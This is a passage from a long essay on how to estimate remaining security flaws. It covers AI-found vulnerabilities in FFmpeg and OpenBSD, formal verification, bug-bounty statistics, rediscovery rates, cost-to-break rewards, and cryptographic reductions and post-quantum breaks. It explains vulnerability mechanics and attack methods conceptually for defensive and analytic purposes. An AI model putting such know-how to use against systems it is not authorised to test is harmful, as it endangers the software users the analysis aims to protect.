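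Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and one of the three, had concluded from this that a defender can do far more testing than an attacker and still lose, because the attacker needs only one bug and the defender has to find nearly all of them. In his example, from *Why Information Security is Hard*, a product has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. The attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million. After a year the attacker has found about one bug and the defender about 10,000, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would take the defender ten times as many hours.) After ten years the attacker will have about ten bugs, and the defender will probably have found only one of them.

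The size of this advantage depends on Anderson's assumption that all the bugs are equally rare. If some are much easier to find than others, both sides tend to find the easy ones first, which helps the defender. Suppose instead that the million bugs are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude in rarity, and that the defender fixes every bug found in 10 million hours of testing before the attacker starts. By the 1/t law, the attacker will still find about four bugs in 1,000 hours. If the product started with only 1,000 bugs, the attacker would have about a one-in-230 chance of finding any. Anderson's point is therefore strongest for large and complicated products, which he had in mind.

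He also suggested two remedies. A single change, such as a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program), may remove thousands of similar bugs at once. Designers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, adds that defenders can reverse the asymmetry by monitoring their systems, because an intruder must then avoid every mistake that would reveal the break-in. This helps only if the defenders can respond before the intruder achieves his goal.

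Who does the testing matters as much as how long it lasts. Anderson observes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or research students seeking glory. He describes the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash card PINs, which had existed for about 20 years with little notice from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The processors had gone two decades without a published break mostly because few people had seriously tried to break them.

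### The flaw on a well-tested line

FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for most browsers and streaming services, has been tested extensively, and researchers have written papers about fuzzing libraries like it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic said that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

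*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw. The video format H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the block yet. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never get near that value. But the counter that numbers the slices can go past 65,535. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats unowned blocks as part of that slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes.

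The confusion about the number dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability. Every fuzzer and human reviewer since then missed it. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because it would be hard to exploit for anything beyond a crash.

Five million harmless runs are good evidence that the line works for the values it usually receives. If the runs had been independent trials, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below one in 1.6 million, which was probably correct for videos like the fuzzers'. The bug depended on a number that those videos almost never produced. A tool that measures which lines have run would have marked the line as thoroughly tested. In Böhme's terms, it belonged to a very common species and added nothing to f₁.

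The model could read the code, so it did not need to find such a frame by chance. Anthropic's researchers gave copies of the model the source code, asked them to find a vulnerability and pointed each copy at a different file. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. A reader who notices that the counter can go higher than the table allows will ask what happens at the limit, however rarely random videos reach it. Anthropic also sent FFmpeg working patches, and the project thanked the company for them.

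The blogger tosanjay reports that several other groups found the same flaw with their own AI tools after the announcement. Tosanjay also detected signs of it in the compiled program for less than $12, but had already named the right part of FFmpeg in the instructions. The first attempt missed the full pattern, and no test run confirmed the second attempt's result. A flaw is much easier to find when one knows it exists, so these repeat findings are weak evidence of how hard the first discovery was.

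Carlini and colleagues give better cost figures for another flaw, which was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Since 1998, OpenBSD had supported a faster way of confirming which pieces of a network message had arrived. The model found that two small errors in this code, combined with a number that wraps round from very large to negative, let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections.

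The search took 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, 100 runs would miss it 90 per cent of the time, and another 1,000 runs would miss it 37 per cent of the time. The real odds varied because each run concentrated on a different file. A clean result from this method therefore also needs a bound, which is not especially low, although it covers a different kind of flaw.

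The model also found flaws in many other heavily fuzzed projects. Carlini and colleagues ran it once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from Google's fuzzing service. It caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had caused about 250 to 275 crashes at those two levels and never gained complete control. For these constantly fuzzed projects, a clean fuzzing record had been weak evidence about what a capable reader of the code would find. The much larger total of flaws that the model reported elsewhere is best considered alongside bug bounty records.

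### Proofs that cover every input

A developer can also try to prove that a program has no flaw of a certain kind. In *formal verification*, someone states precisely what the program must do or never do, describes mathematically how its instructions behave, and writes a proof that the program meets the statement. A computer then checks every step. For FFmpeg, the statement might have been that the decoder never writes outside its memory. Since nothing in the code limited the number of slices, a proof would have had to cover slice 65,535, and would have failed there until somebody fixed the bug.

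More attempts don't strengthen such a proof, because it already covers every input within its model. An adaptive attacker gains nothing by learning or waiting within that model, but he can attack what it leaves out.

A proof can leave out the code itself. Böhme mentions a thief who stole $31 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in July 2017 by exploiting a flaw in the implementation of a protocol whose design had been formally verified. The specification can also be incomplete. A program that provably never misuses memory may still send a customer's records to the wrong person if the specification doesn't forbid it.

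The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that allocates a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its source code meets its specification, and they later proved that it enforces the separation between programs. The proofs assume that the processor behaves as their model of it describes, and that model covers the results of instructions but not how long they take.

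In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of side-channel attacks on most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work can leave traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can sometimes work out another program's secret by timing how quickly the processor fetches certain data. Spectre showed that real processors could leak information by a route that the theorems about seL4 had never covered. This did not disprove the theorems, but anyone who had read "proved secure" as "secure on this machine" was mistaken.

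The other main limit on verification used to be the amount of expert work it took. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, which few projects could spare. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* shows that proofs are now practical for ordinary software as well as for a few exceptional systems.

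The properties are narrower than the full correctness of seL4 and hold only under certain conditions. One result concerns a library for chips that use RISC-V, an open processor design. It proves that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. For the inputs it covers, this is a much stronger result than a billion clean runs. It does not cover programs that do several things at once, errors unrelated to memory, or larger inputs. The size limit could matter for a flaw like FFmpeg's. A frame with 65,536 slices takes up at least 65,536 bytes, so a correct proof for every video of up to 10,000 bytes would still have missed the flaw.

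## What do bug-bounty records and unclaimed rewards show?

Few companies can prove that their software has no flaws, so many run a *bug bounty*, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report security flaws, usually with higher payments for more serious ones. Unlike the cracking contests that Schneier criticised, a bounty continues after the first success, so over the years the company fixes many flaws and collects a long list of dated reports. Companies would like to use that list to estimate how many flaws remain.

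### Why reports dry up

A *discovery curve* plots the total number of flaws found against time or, better, against the effort spent looking. A flattening curve is a sign of few remaining flaws only if the search has stayed the same, but owners often read it that way regardless.

Suppose hunters report 100 flaws in a product in one year and 50 in the next. If they worked 10,000 hours each year, an hour of searching has become half as productive, so the flaws they know how to find are running out. If they worked 10,000 hours in the first year and 5,000 in the second, they found one flaw per 100 hours in both years, which shows no sign of depletion. Bounty records seldom include hours. Even when hours are constant, reports may decline because everybody uses the same tools and those tools have found most of what they can.

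Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The number of people committing repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A year with few repairs may therefore have had fewer flaws to repair or fewer people repairing them.

Bounty hunters also leave for other programmes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies run bounties, up to February 2016. Reports typically came in a burst within weeks of launch and then declined roughly as t^−0.4, where t is time since launch. At that rate, weekly reports fall by about a quarter each time a programme's age doubles. The total grows as t^0.6 and never levels off, so a two-year-old programme can expect about half as many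 reports in its next two years as in its first two. Programmes varied a good deal. Twitter's reports came in at an almost constant rate, and those of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

For a single hunter in a single programme, returns diminish much faster. The frequency of a hunter's kth find fell as k^−1.85, so there were about 14 tenth finds for every 1,000 first finds. A hunter who reached the tenth had earned about 25 times the first reward in total. Multiplying the chance of getting there by those earnings gives an expected payoff about a third of that for the first find. When Maillart and colleagues did the same calculation for all programmes combined, the expected payoff at the tenth find was about one and a half times that at the first. Hunters can therefore expect to earn more by collecting the easier finds in one programme and moving to another. In months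 when new programmes opened, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports for each new one.

A programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory that every tester tries different things and so exposes different bugs. They advise companies to recruit newcomers rather than work harder to keep their best performers. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation would look the same if products with many easy flaws attracted many hunters. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how much time anyone spent.

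When reports to a bug-bounty program have nearly stopped, the product's owner can raise the rewards and bring in capable people who have never seen the product. If these newcomers also find little, it is less likely that reports fell because the earlier hunters had tired of looking.

### Does repairing flaws use up the supply?

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing flaws noticeably reduces their number. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, the security writer Dan Geer believes that flaws are scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. The paper itself concludes that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find.

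In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a public database of flaws from May 2003 to test whether repairs were using up the supply. If they were, people should have found fewer flaws in a given release as it got older. He examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 known flaws each. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the discoveries for each release and found no significant decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for flaws from 1999. Rescorla concluded that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, and therefore gave no reason to believe that finding and fixing flaws was improving software much.

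This does not show that the supply of flaws never shrinks. For Red Hat, the best-fitting line fell by 0.63 flaws per quarter, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 1.5 to a rise of 0.2. The data included only 51 Red Hat flaws, too few to rule out either no decline or a fast one.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied in 2006 with better data on one system. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first, and they searched its old source code by hand to find when each of 140 reported flaws had entered it. The May 1998 version already contained 87 of them. People reported 58 of those old flaws in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study period and 28 in the second. The 95 per cent intervals for the two counts, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap.

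Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of how reports become rarer. Only one fitted acceptably, and from it they estimated that people had by then found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. The decline is much better established than this percentage. Their model is logarithmic, so the total number of flaws it predicts grows without limit as people keep searching. Extending the fitted curve for another seven and a half years gives about 50 more flaws, more than the 42 estimated to remain.

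They also acknowledge that they had no measure of effort, so the reports may have halved partly because people were looking less for flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. A long decline under sustained attention makes depletion more credible, at least for the kinds of flaw people were looking for. But the 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in OpenBSD in 2026 was present for most of the original study, while reports were falling.

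### Two people, one flaw

If the supply of flaws is small, independent hunters should often find the same ones. Rescorla's case against disclosure depended on how often this happens. Publishing a flaw helps criminals attack everyone who hasn't installed the repair, so he argued that disclosure is worthwhile only if criminals would probably have found the flaw anyway. With a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery, secret attacks would have to do nine times as much damage as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile.

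Two studies from 2017 tried to measure that chance. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, draws on a private collection of more than 200 *exploits*, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. All of them were for *zero-day* flaws, for which the software's maker had not published a repair. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.76 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years covered.

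Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records of 2,679 mostly serious flaws and counted how many had more than one independent finder:

| Software | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (an encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

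The gap exists mainly because the studies compared different searchers. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found what a private group already had. That group wanted flaws useful for attacks and may have used different methods from people who report flaws to manufacturers. Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties reported the same flaw to the same project. Those parties often use the same tools, and a published flaw in one part of a program encourages others to look there, so their finds should overlap more. Easy flaws are also more likely to be found by more than one party. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates affected 16.9 per cent of its most serious flaws and 28.1 per cent of those one level down.

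Record-keeping also affects the measured rate of duplicate reports. People have little reason to report a flaw again once its repair is public, so Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only between the first report and the repair. They also missed duplicates that projects never recorded. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Other errors raised the rates in an earlier version of the study, which counted duplicates that Google's own fuzzing system had generated and repeat reports from the same person. Removing such cases lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

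RAND's yearly figure of 5.76 per cent also seems low given its own data on how long exploits last. A quarter of them died within about a year and a half, which at a steady rate would be 17 per cent a year. The difference may be partly because an exploit can also die when its own finder publishes the flaw, and because the 5.76 per cent is a median over yearly intervals.

Neither study measured how often attackers find a flaw that someone else is keeping secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this point about RAND's figures, since critics of government stockpiles of such flaws worry mainly about rival spies, who don't publish what they find.

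An owner can use the rediscovery rate as a rough measure of how severely the public search tests a system. Of every 100 serious flaws reported in Chrome, about 89 had no report from anyone else before the repair. If the owner suspects a particular flaw of that kind, a similar period without a report should therefore lower the odds that it exists by only about a tenth. Many of those periods lasted only weeks, and years without a report would be stronger evidence.

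### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between different searchers' findings can also give an estimate of the total number of flaws. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose team A finds 50 flaws in a program. Team B works separately on the same version and finds 40, of which 10 are also on A's list. B has found 10 of A's 50, or 20 per cent. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 40 finds should also be about 20 per cent of the total, so there are about

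(50 × 40)/10 = 200

flaws. The teams have found 80 between them, which leaves about 120. The estimate is sensitive to chance when the overlap is small. With 14 flaws in common instead of 10 it would have been 143, and with 6 it would have been 333.

A more serious problem is that the same flaws tend to be easy for both teams to find. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, but both teams use fuzzers that can reach only 100 of them. Each team finds a random 50 of those 100, with about 25 in common. The formula gives an estimate of (50 × 50)/25 = 100 flaws in total. The teams have found 75 different flaws, so they conclude that 25 are left, when there are 925. Their estimate is correct for the flaws that fuzzers can reach, but an attacker who reads the code can look for the other 900.

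The size of the error follows from the chances of discovery. Let a be team A's chance of finding a given flaw and b team B's. With many flaws, the estimate is close to

N × (average a × average b)/(average of a × b)

where N is the true number. In the example, each team's average chance is 0.05, because it has an even chance of finding a tenth of the flaws and no chance of finding the rest. The average of the product is 0.025, so the formula gives a tenth of the true number. Whenever flaws that are easy for one team are also easy for the other, the average of the product is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. Shared training, tools and reading all have this effect.

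The formula can also overestimate the total. If A studies only the code that handles network messages and B only the code that opens files, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula will give an enormous total even if they have found nearly everything. Repairs have the same effect. If a company fixes the flaws A finds before B starts, B cannot find them again, so the duplicates in a live bounty programme cannot go straight into the formula. If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate of how many flaws there are.

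### The price of a break

An owner can also offer a reward and see whether anyone claims it. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring security by the *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw. This differs from counting flaws, because a program with thousands of flaws could in principle be expensive to break if every one were very hard to find.

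A reward can set an upper or a lower bound on a product's cost to break. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the rival product's cost to break is at most $5,000. To set a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Schechter argued that it can then claim a cost to break of at least the reward, because anyone able to find a flaw for less would have done so and taken the profit. His example was the company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used by its cipher.

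He also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it. If nobody claims it at $5,000 and somebody does at $6,000, the cheapest break probably costs about $6,000. A hunter who waits for a higher reward risks losing the money to a rival. Ozment later analysed the scheme as an auction and described some fundamental problems with it.

As with a contest prize, an unclaimed reward sets a lower limit on the cost to break only if capable people know about the reward, expect to receive it and can't earn more elsewhere. Suppose a hunter believes that if she finds a flaw, she has only a one-in-four chance of being first and having the sponsor accept her report. A $10,000 reward is then worth $2,500 to her, and if it goes unclaimed, the cost to break could be as low as $2,500. If a criminal would pay her $50,000 for the same flaw, the unclaimed $10,000 sets no lower limit. Herr and colleagues write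 that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more than the software's maker. Many hunters would refuse to sell to criminals, and an owner can learn something about those hunters from a reward. But for valuable targets, the owner also has to worry about hunters who would sell.

A system with a cost to break of $10,000 may be unsafe even for protecting things worth less than $10,000. An attacker may be able to use one flaw against thousands of victims and recover the cost by stealing a little from each.

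The reward for finding security holes in qmail illustrates several of these problems. In March 1997 the mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the latest version of qmail, his email delivery program. In 2007 he wrote that nobody had found one, and raised the offer to $1,000.

The unclaimed $500 was weak evidence by itself, because at Schneier's $125 an hour it would have paid for four hours of an expert's time. But qmail ran on a great many mail servers, and its author had publicly dared people to break it, so a hole would have brought its finder a reputation worth far more than the reward. The decade without a payment was therefore better evidence of careful programming than the reward alone would have made it.

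The qmail reward also went unclaimed partly because of how a qualifying flaw was defined. In 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski published several flaws in qmail that appeared on 64-bit computers with several gigabytes of memory. Bernstein rejected the claim because, he said, nobody gives that much memory to the part of qmail in question. In 2020 the security company Qualys rediscovered the flaws and showed that an attacker could use one of them to run commands remotely on a mail server, through another part of qmail that had no memory limit by default. The flaw had been in qmail since the 1990s, when few computers had enough memory to trigger it. By 2020 ordinary computers had enough, so qmail had become easier to break even though its code had not changed.

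### Thousands of new finds in 2026

Better search methods can lower the cost to break much faster than bigger computers did for qmail. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD, so they could search their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

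Firefox gives the clearest comparison. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the code was presumably the same in both versions, so the increase must have come mainly from the search, though the effort may have differed as well as the model. Either way, it would have been wrong to conclude from the much smaller earlier count that Firefox was running out of flaws, even though Shi and colleagues had found it becoming less vulnerable for years.

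Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, or 90.6 per cent, and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. If the unchecked reports are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, which would make the model's count of 6,202 more than 50 per cent too high.

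These totals are poor evidence of how many flaws the model missed. Anthropic did not publish how many hours the model searched or how many flaws it found each week, so nobody can draw a discovery curve from the update. Running the same model again on the repaired code would show whether it was running out of flaws it could find. An owner would need a searcher with different methods, as in the capture-recapture example, to learn about the flaws the model cannot find.

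Repairs were also far behind. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source projects by then, and the projects had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had probably missed some patches, but several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. A project in that position may announce about the same number of repairs every month no matter how many flaws people find. If it then asks hunters to hold back their reports, its discovery curve will flatten while the number of known, unrepaired flaws grows.

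## How does cryptography reason about adaptive attackers?

A bug bounty's record describes the people who happened to search and the methods they used. Cryptographers want to make claims about every possible attacker, including those with methods nobody has invented yet. To do this, they state exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, and otherwise limit only the attacker's time and number of tries.

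### The chosen-ciphertext game

These rules take the form of a game between an attacker and a referee. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt it. The usual test for such a scheme is the *adaptive chosen-ciphertext game*:

1. The referee generates the two keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker submits encrypted messages, or *ciphertexts*, and the referee decrypts them. The attacker sees each answer before choosing the next ciphertext.
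3. The attacker writes two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the challenge.
4. The attacker can ask for more decryptions, of anything except the challenge.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the challenge contains.

A blind guess is right half the time. The attacker's *advantage* is how much better than that the attacker does, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

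advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has an advantage of 90 per cent. (Some textbooks leave out the doubling.)

The game lets the attacker have messages decrypted, which few real systems do for strangers, but many systems reveal something about what they decrypt. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers sent a distinctive error message whenever a ciphertext decrypted to something badly formatted. About a million such replies were enough to decrypt a recorded session. A scheme that is secure in the game resists this kind of attack, because the attacker in the game gets whole decryptions and still learns nothing useful about the challenge.

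A scheme is secure in this sense if every attacker who takes at most t steps and asks for at most q decryptions has an advantage of at most ε, where ε is very small. An attacker is any program that stays within these limits, however it uses the earlier answers. Ten thousand failed campaigns would sample at most ten thousand of these programs. The definition also addresses Herley's complaint about the "sufficiently motivated attacker", because t and q set numerical limits on what the attacker can do.

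### Two numbers

Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and attackers can do nothing better than try keys. If they try 2⁶⁴ different keys, the chance that one of them is right is

2⁶⁴ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴

or about one in 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would need 585 years to make that many guesses. As with the secret 64-bit input, learning doesn't help, and the hazard after 2⁶⁴ failures is practically the same as at the start.

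Someone who knew only that 2⁶⁴ guesses had failed could use the rule of three to put the success rate per guess below 3/2⁶⁴. The actual rate is about 55 billion billion times lower. No feasible test could establish a rate that low, but anyone can calculate it from the length of the key. Like the odds for Bramah's lock, the calculation holds only for an attacker who guesses blindly.

The other number is the *birthday bound*, which estimates the chance that two random draws match. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In general, if someone draws q times at random from N possibilities, the chance of a match is about q²/(2N), as long as that is small.

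Some ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size. In one common way of using them, each encrypted block is like a random draw, and if two of them match, an eavesdropper learns how two blocks of the original message differ. With 64-bit blocks, the chance of a match reaches 39 per cent after 2³² blocks, or only 34 gigabytes of data. With 128-bit blocks, the chance after the same number of blocks is about one in 37 billion billion.

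A longer key would not change these figures, because the eavesdropper only has to wait for a match and doesn't need to find a flaw in the cipher. To keep the chance of a match below one in a million, the owner has to change the key after encrypting about 49 megabytes with 64-bit blocks, or about 420 million gigabytes with 128-bit blocks.

### What a reduction proves

Nobody has proved that any practical public-key scheme is secure in this sense without relying on an unproven assumption. Such a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptographers instead prove *reductions*, which are methods for turning any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to some mathematical problem. If that problem is too hard to solve, no such attack exists.

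Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme has one of the simplest reductions. The public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder. To decrypt, the receiver has to find a number whose square leaves the same remainder when divided by n, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes.

Now suppose that somebody has a program that decrypts without knowing them. The following steps use it to find the primes:

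1. Pick a random number x, square it, and give the remainder to the program.
2. The remainder has four square roots, which are x, n − x and two others. The program has no way of knowing which of them was the starting point, so half the time it returns one of the two others. Call that one y.
3. The largest number that divides both x − y and n is then one of the secret primes.

With n = 77 and x = 10, the square is 100 and the remainder is 23. If the program returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, then 45 − 10 = 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7.

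The argument holds whatever the program does internally, so nobody has to list the possible attacks. The proof that the black-box backdoors are undetectable had the same form, and its hard problem was forging a signature.

But Rabin's proof covers only an attacker who has to decrypt without help. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the referee decrypts on request, so the attacker can follow the same three steps with the referee in place of the program. Each request has an even chance of revealing the primes, and ten requests reveal them 99.9 per cent of the time. The simplest form of the scheme is therefore very easy to break in this game, even though breaking it without help is as hard as factoring. Cryptographers have since designed schemes with reductions for the chosen-ciphertext game. Those proofs are harder because the reduction has to answer the attacker's requests without the secret key.

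Reductions also differ in how much work they add to an attack. Suppose turning an attack into a solution multiplies the work by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and solving the problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps.

### The argument over "provable security"

Many cryptographers call schemes with a reduction "provably secure". Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized this usage in a series of papers that began in 2004 with "Another Look at 'Provable Security'". They preferred the term "reductionist arguments", since the word "proof" suggests a certainty that the results lack. The problem assumed to be hard may turn out to be easy, and a real attacker may use something outside the game, such as the time a decryption takes. They also complained that designers often cited a reduction with a large loss and then chose key sizes as if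 there were no loss.

Their other worry was that few people check long proofs carefully. One of their examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Its designers published it in 1994 with a proof that people took to cover adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument. Others then repaired the proof for RSA, but with a larger loss. A more serious case came in 2018, when researchers found an error in the 2004 proof for OCB2, an encryption method that had become an international standard. They could forge a message after seeing a single encryption.

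Ivan Damgård, a cryptographer at Aarhus University, defended reductions in 2007. He argued that design errors usually lead to attacks that bypass the hard problem, and that a reduction excludes exactly those attacks. Bleichenbacher, for example, decrypted messages without factoring anything, and a reduction from RSA would have ruled out his attack. Damgård concluded that designing systems to allow reductions was "the only reasonable approach".

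Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, points out that Damgård's "usually" rests on isolated anecdotes. The critics had collected many failures of "provably secure" systems, but had not counted the failures among other systems or the total number of systems of each type. Bernstein adds that a rule to use only schemes with reductions excludes nothing unless it specifies which underlying problems are acceptable, because every scheme is provably as secure as itself.

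Even so, reductions let a new scheme, which has hardly any record of its own, draw on the record of a well-studied problem. If breaking the scheme would mean factoring large numbers, every failed attempt to find a fast factoring method is also evidence that the scheme is secure. This confidence still comes from failed attempts, so it matters how often problems that look hard turn out to be easy.

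### Sixty-nine submissions

In 2017 the US standards institute NIST published 69 complete submissions to a competition for *post-quantum* cryptography, which means encryption and signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein, the mathematician who offered the qmail reward, looked at what had happened to them by November 2023.

He counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that breaking its smallest proposed version was easier than searching for the 128-bit key of AES-128, a standard cipher. If it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the submission as unbroken. Larger or revised versions of a broken submission may still be secure.

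| Group | Submissions | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken by the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

For 20 of the 33, Bernstein lists the attack as demonstrated rather than estimated. Whether an attack counted as a break depended on the game the designers had chosen. An attack using fewer than 6,000 requests broke HILA5, whose designers had claimed security in the chosen-ciphertext game. A fast attack of the same kind on LEDAkem did not count as a break, because LEDAkem's designers had never claimed security in that game. A different attack later broke LEDAkem.

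Cryptanalysts broke 21 of the 69 submissions, or 30 per cent, in the first round, which lasted about a year. Bernstein cites a similar, earlier estimate from the competition that produced AES, that about a third of such designs are publicly broken within 12 months. Over nearly five more years, cryptanalysts broke 12 of the remaining 48, or about 6 per cent a year. The yearly rate of breaks among surviving submissions fell, as it does in any mixed group whose weak members are broken first.

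These numbers also give a rough measure of how severe a test a year of public attack is. The year exposed 21 of the 33 weaknesses known by 2023, or 64 per cent, and that share can only fall as more come to light. Surviving it changed the odds that a submission had one of these weaknesses from 33:36 to 12:36, a likelihood ratio of 0.36. That is useful evidence, but a buyer who wanted a failure rate well below 10 per cent would have needed much more.

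NIST's experts seem to have done worse than random selection. Of the 28 submissions they kept, 10 have since failed, compared with two of the 20 they dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1 per cent of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be weaker. The chosen schemes may also have failed more often because being chosen attracted more attackers, in which case some of the dropped ones may be just as weak.

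Bernstein warns that his calculation treats the failures as independent, which they were not. Four of the ten were similar designs that were broken together, and a single attack broke two more, so the ten failures amount to about six discoveries. He also had his own submissions in the competition and often criticized NIST. But he names the attack behind every failure, so readers can check his list.

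### SIKE and Rainbow

Two of the ten failures were particularly surprising. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, was a finalist in the competition when Ward Beullens broke it in early 2022. His attack took an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop to recover the secret key from the public key.

SIKE, an encryption scheme based on a 2011 design, did even better in the competition but was broken more completely. NIST selected it for the fourth round in July 2022. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break a version meant to be as secure as AES-128. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found a similar attack. Later improvements broke a much larger version in 11 seconds.

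SIKE had a reduction, and nobody found a mistake in it. The underlying problem was to find a secret map between two *elliptic curves*, which are curves whose points can be added together like numbers. Users of the scheme also had to publish where the map sends certain points. The attack combined this information with a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew. The general problem of finding such a map without this information still appears to be hard.

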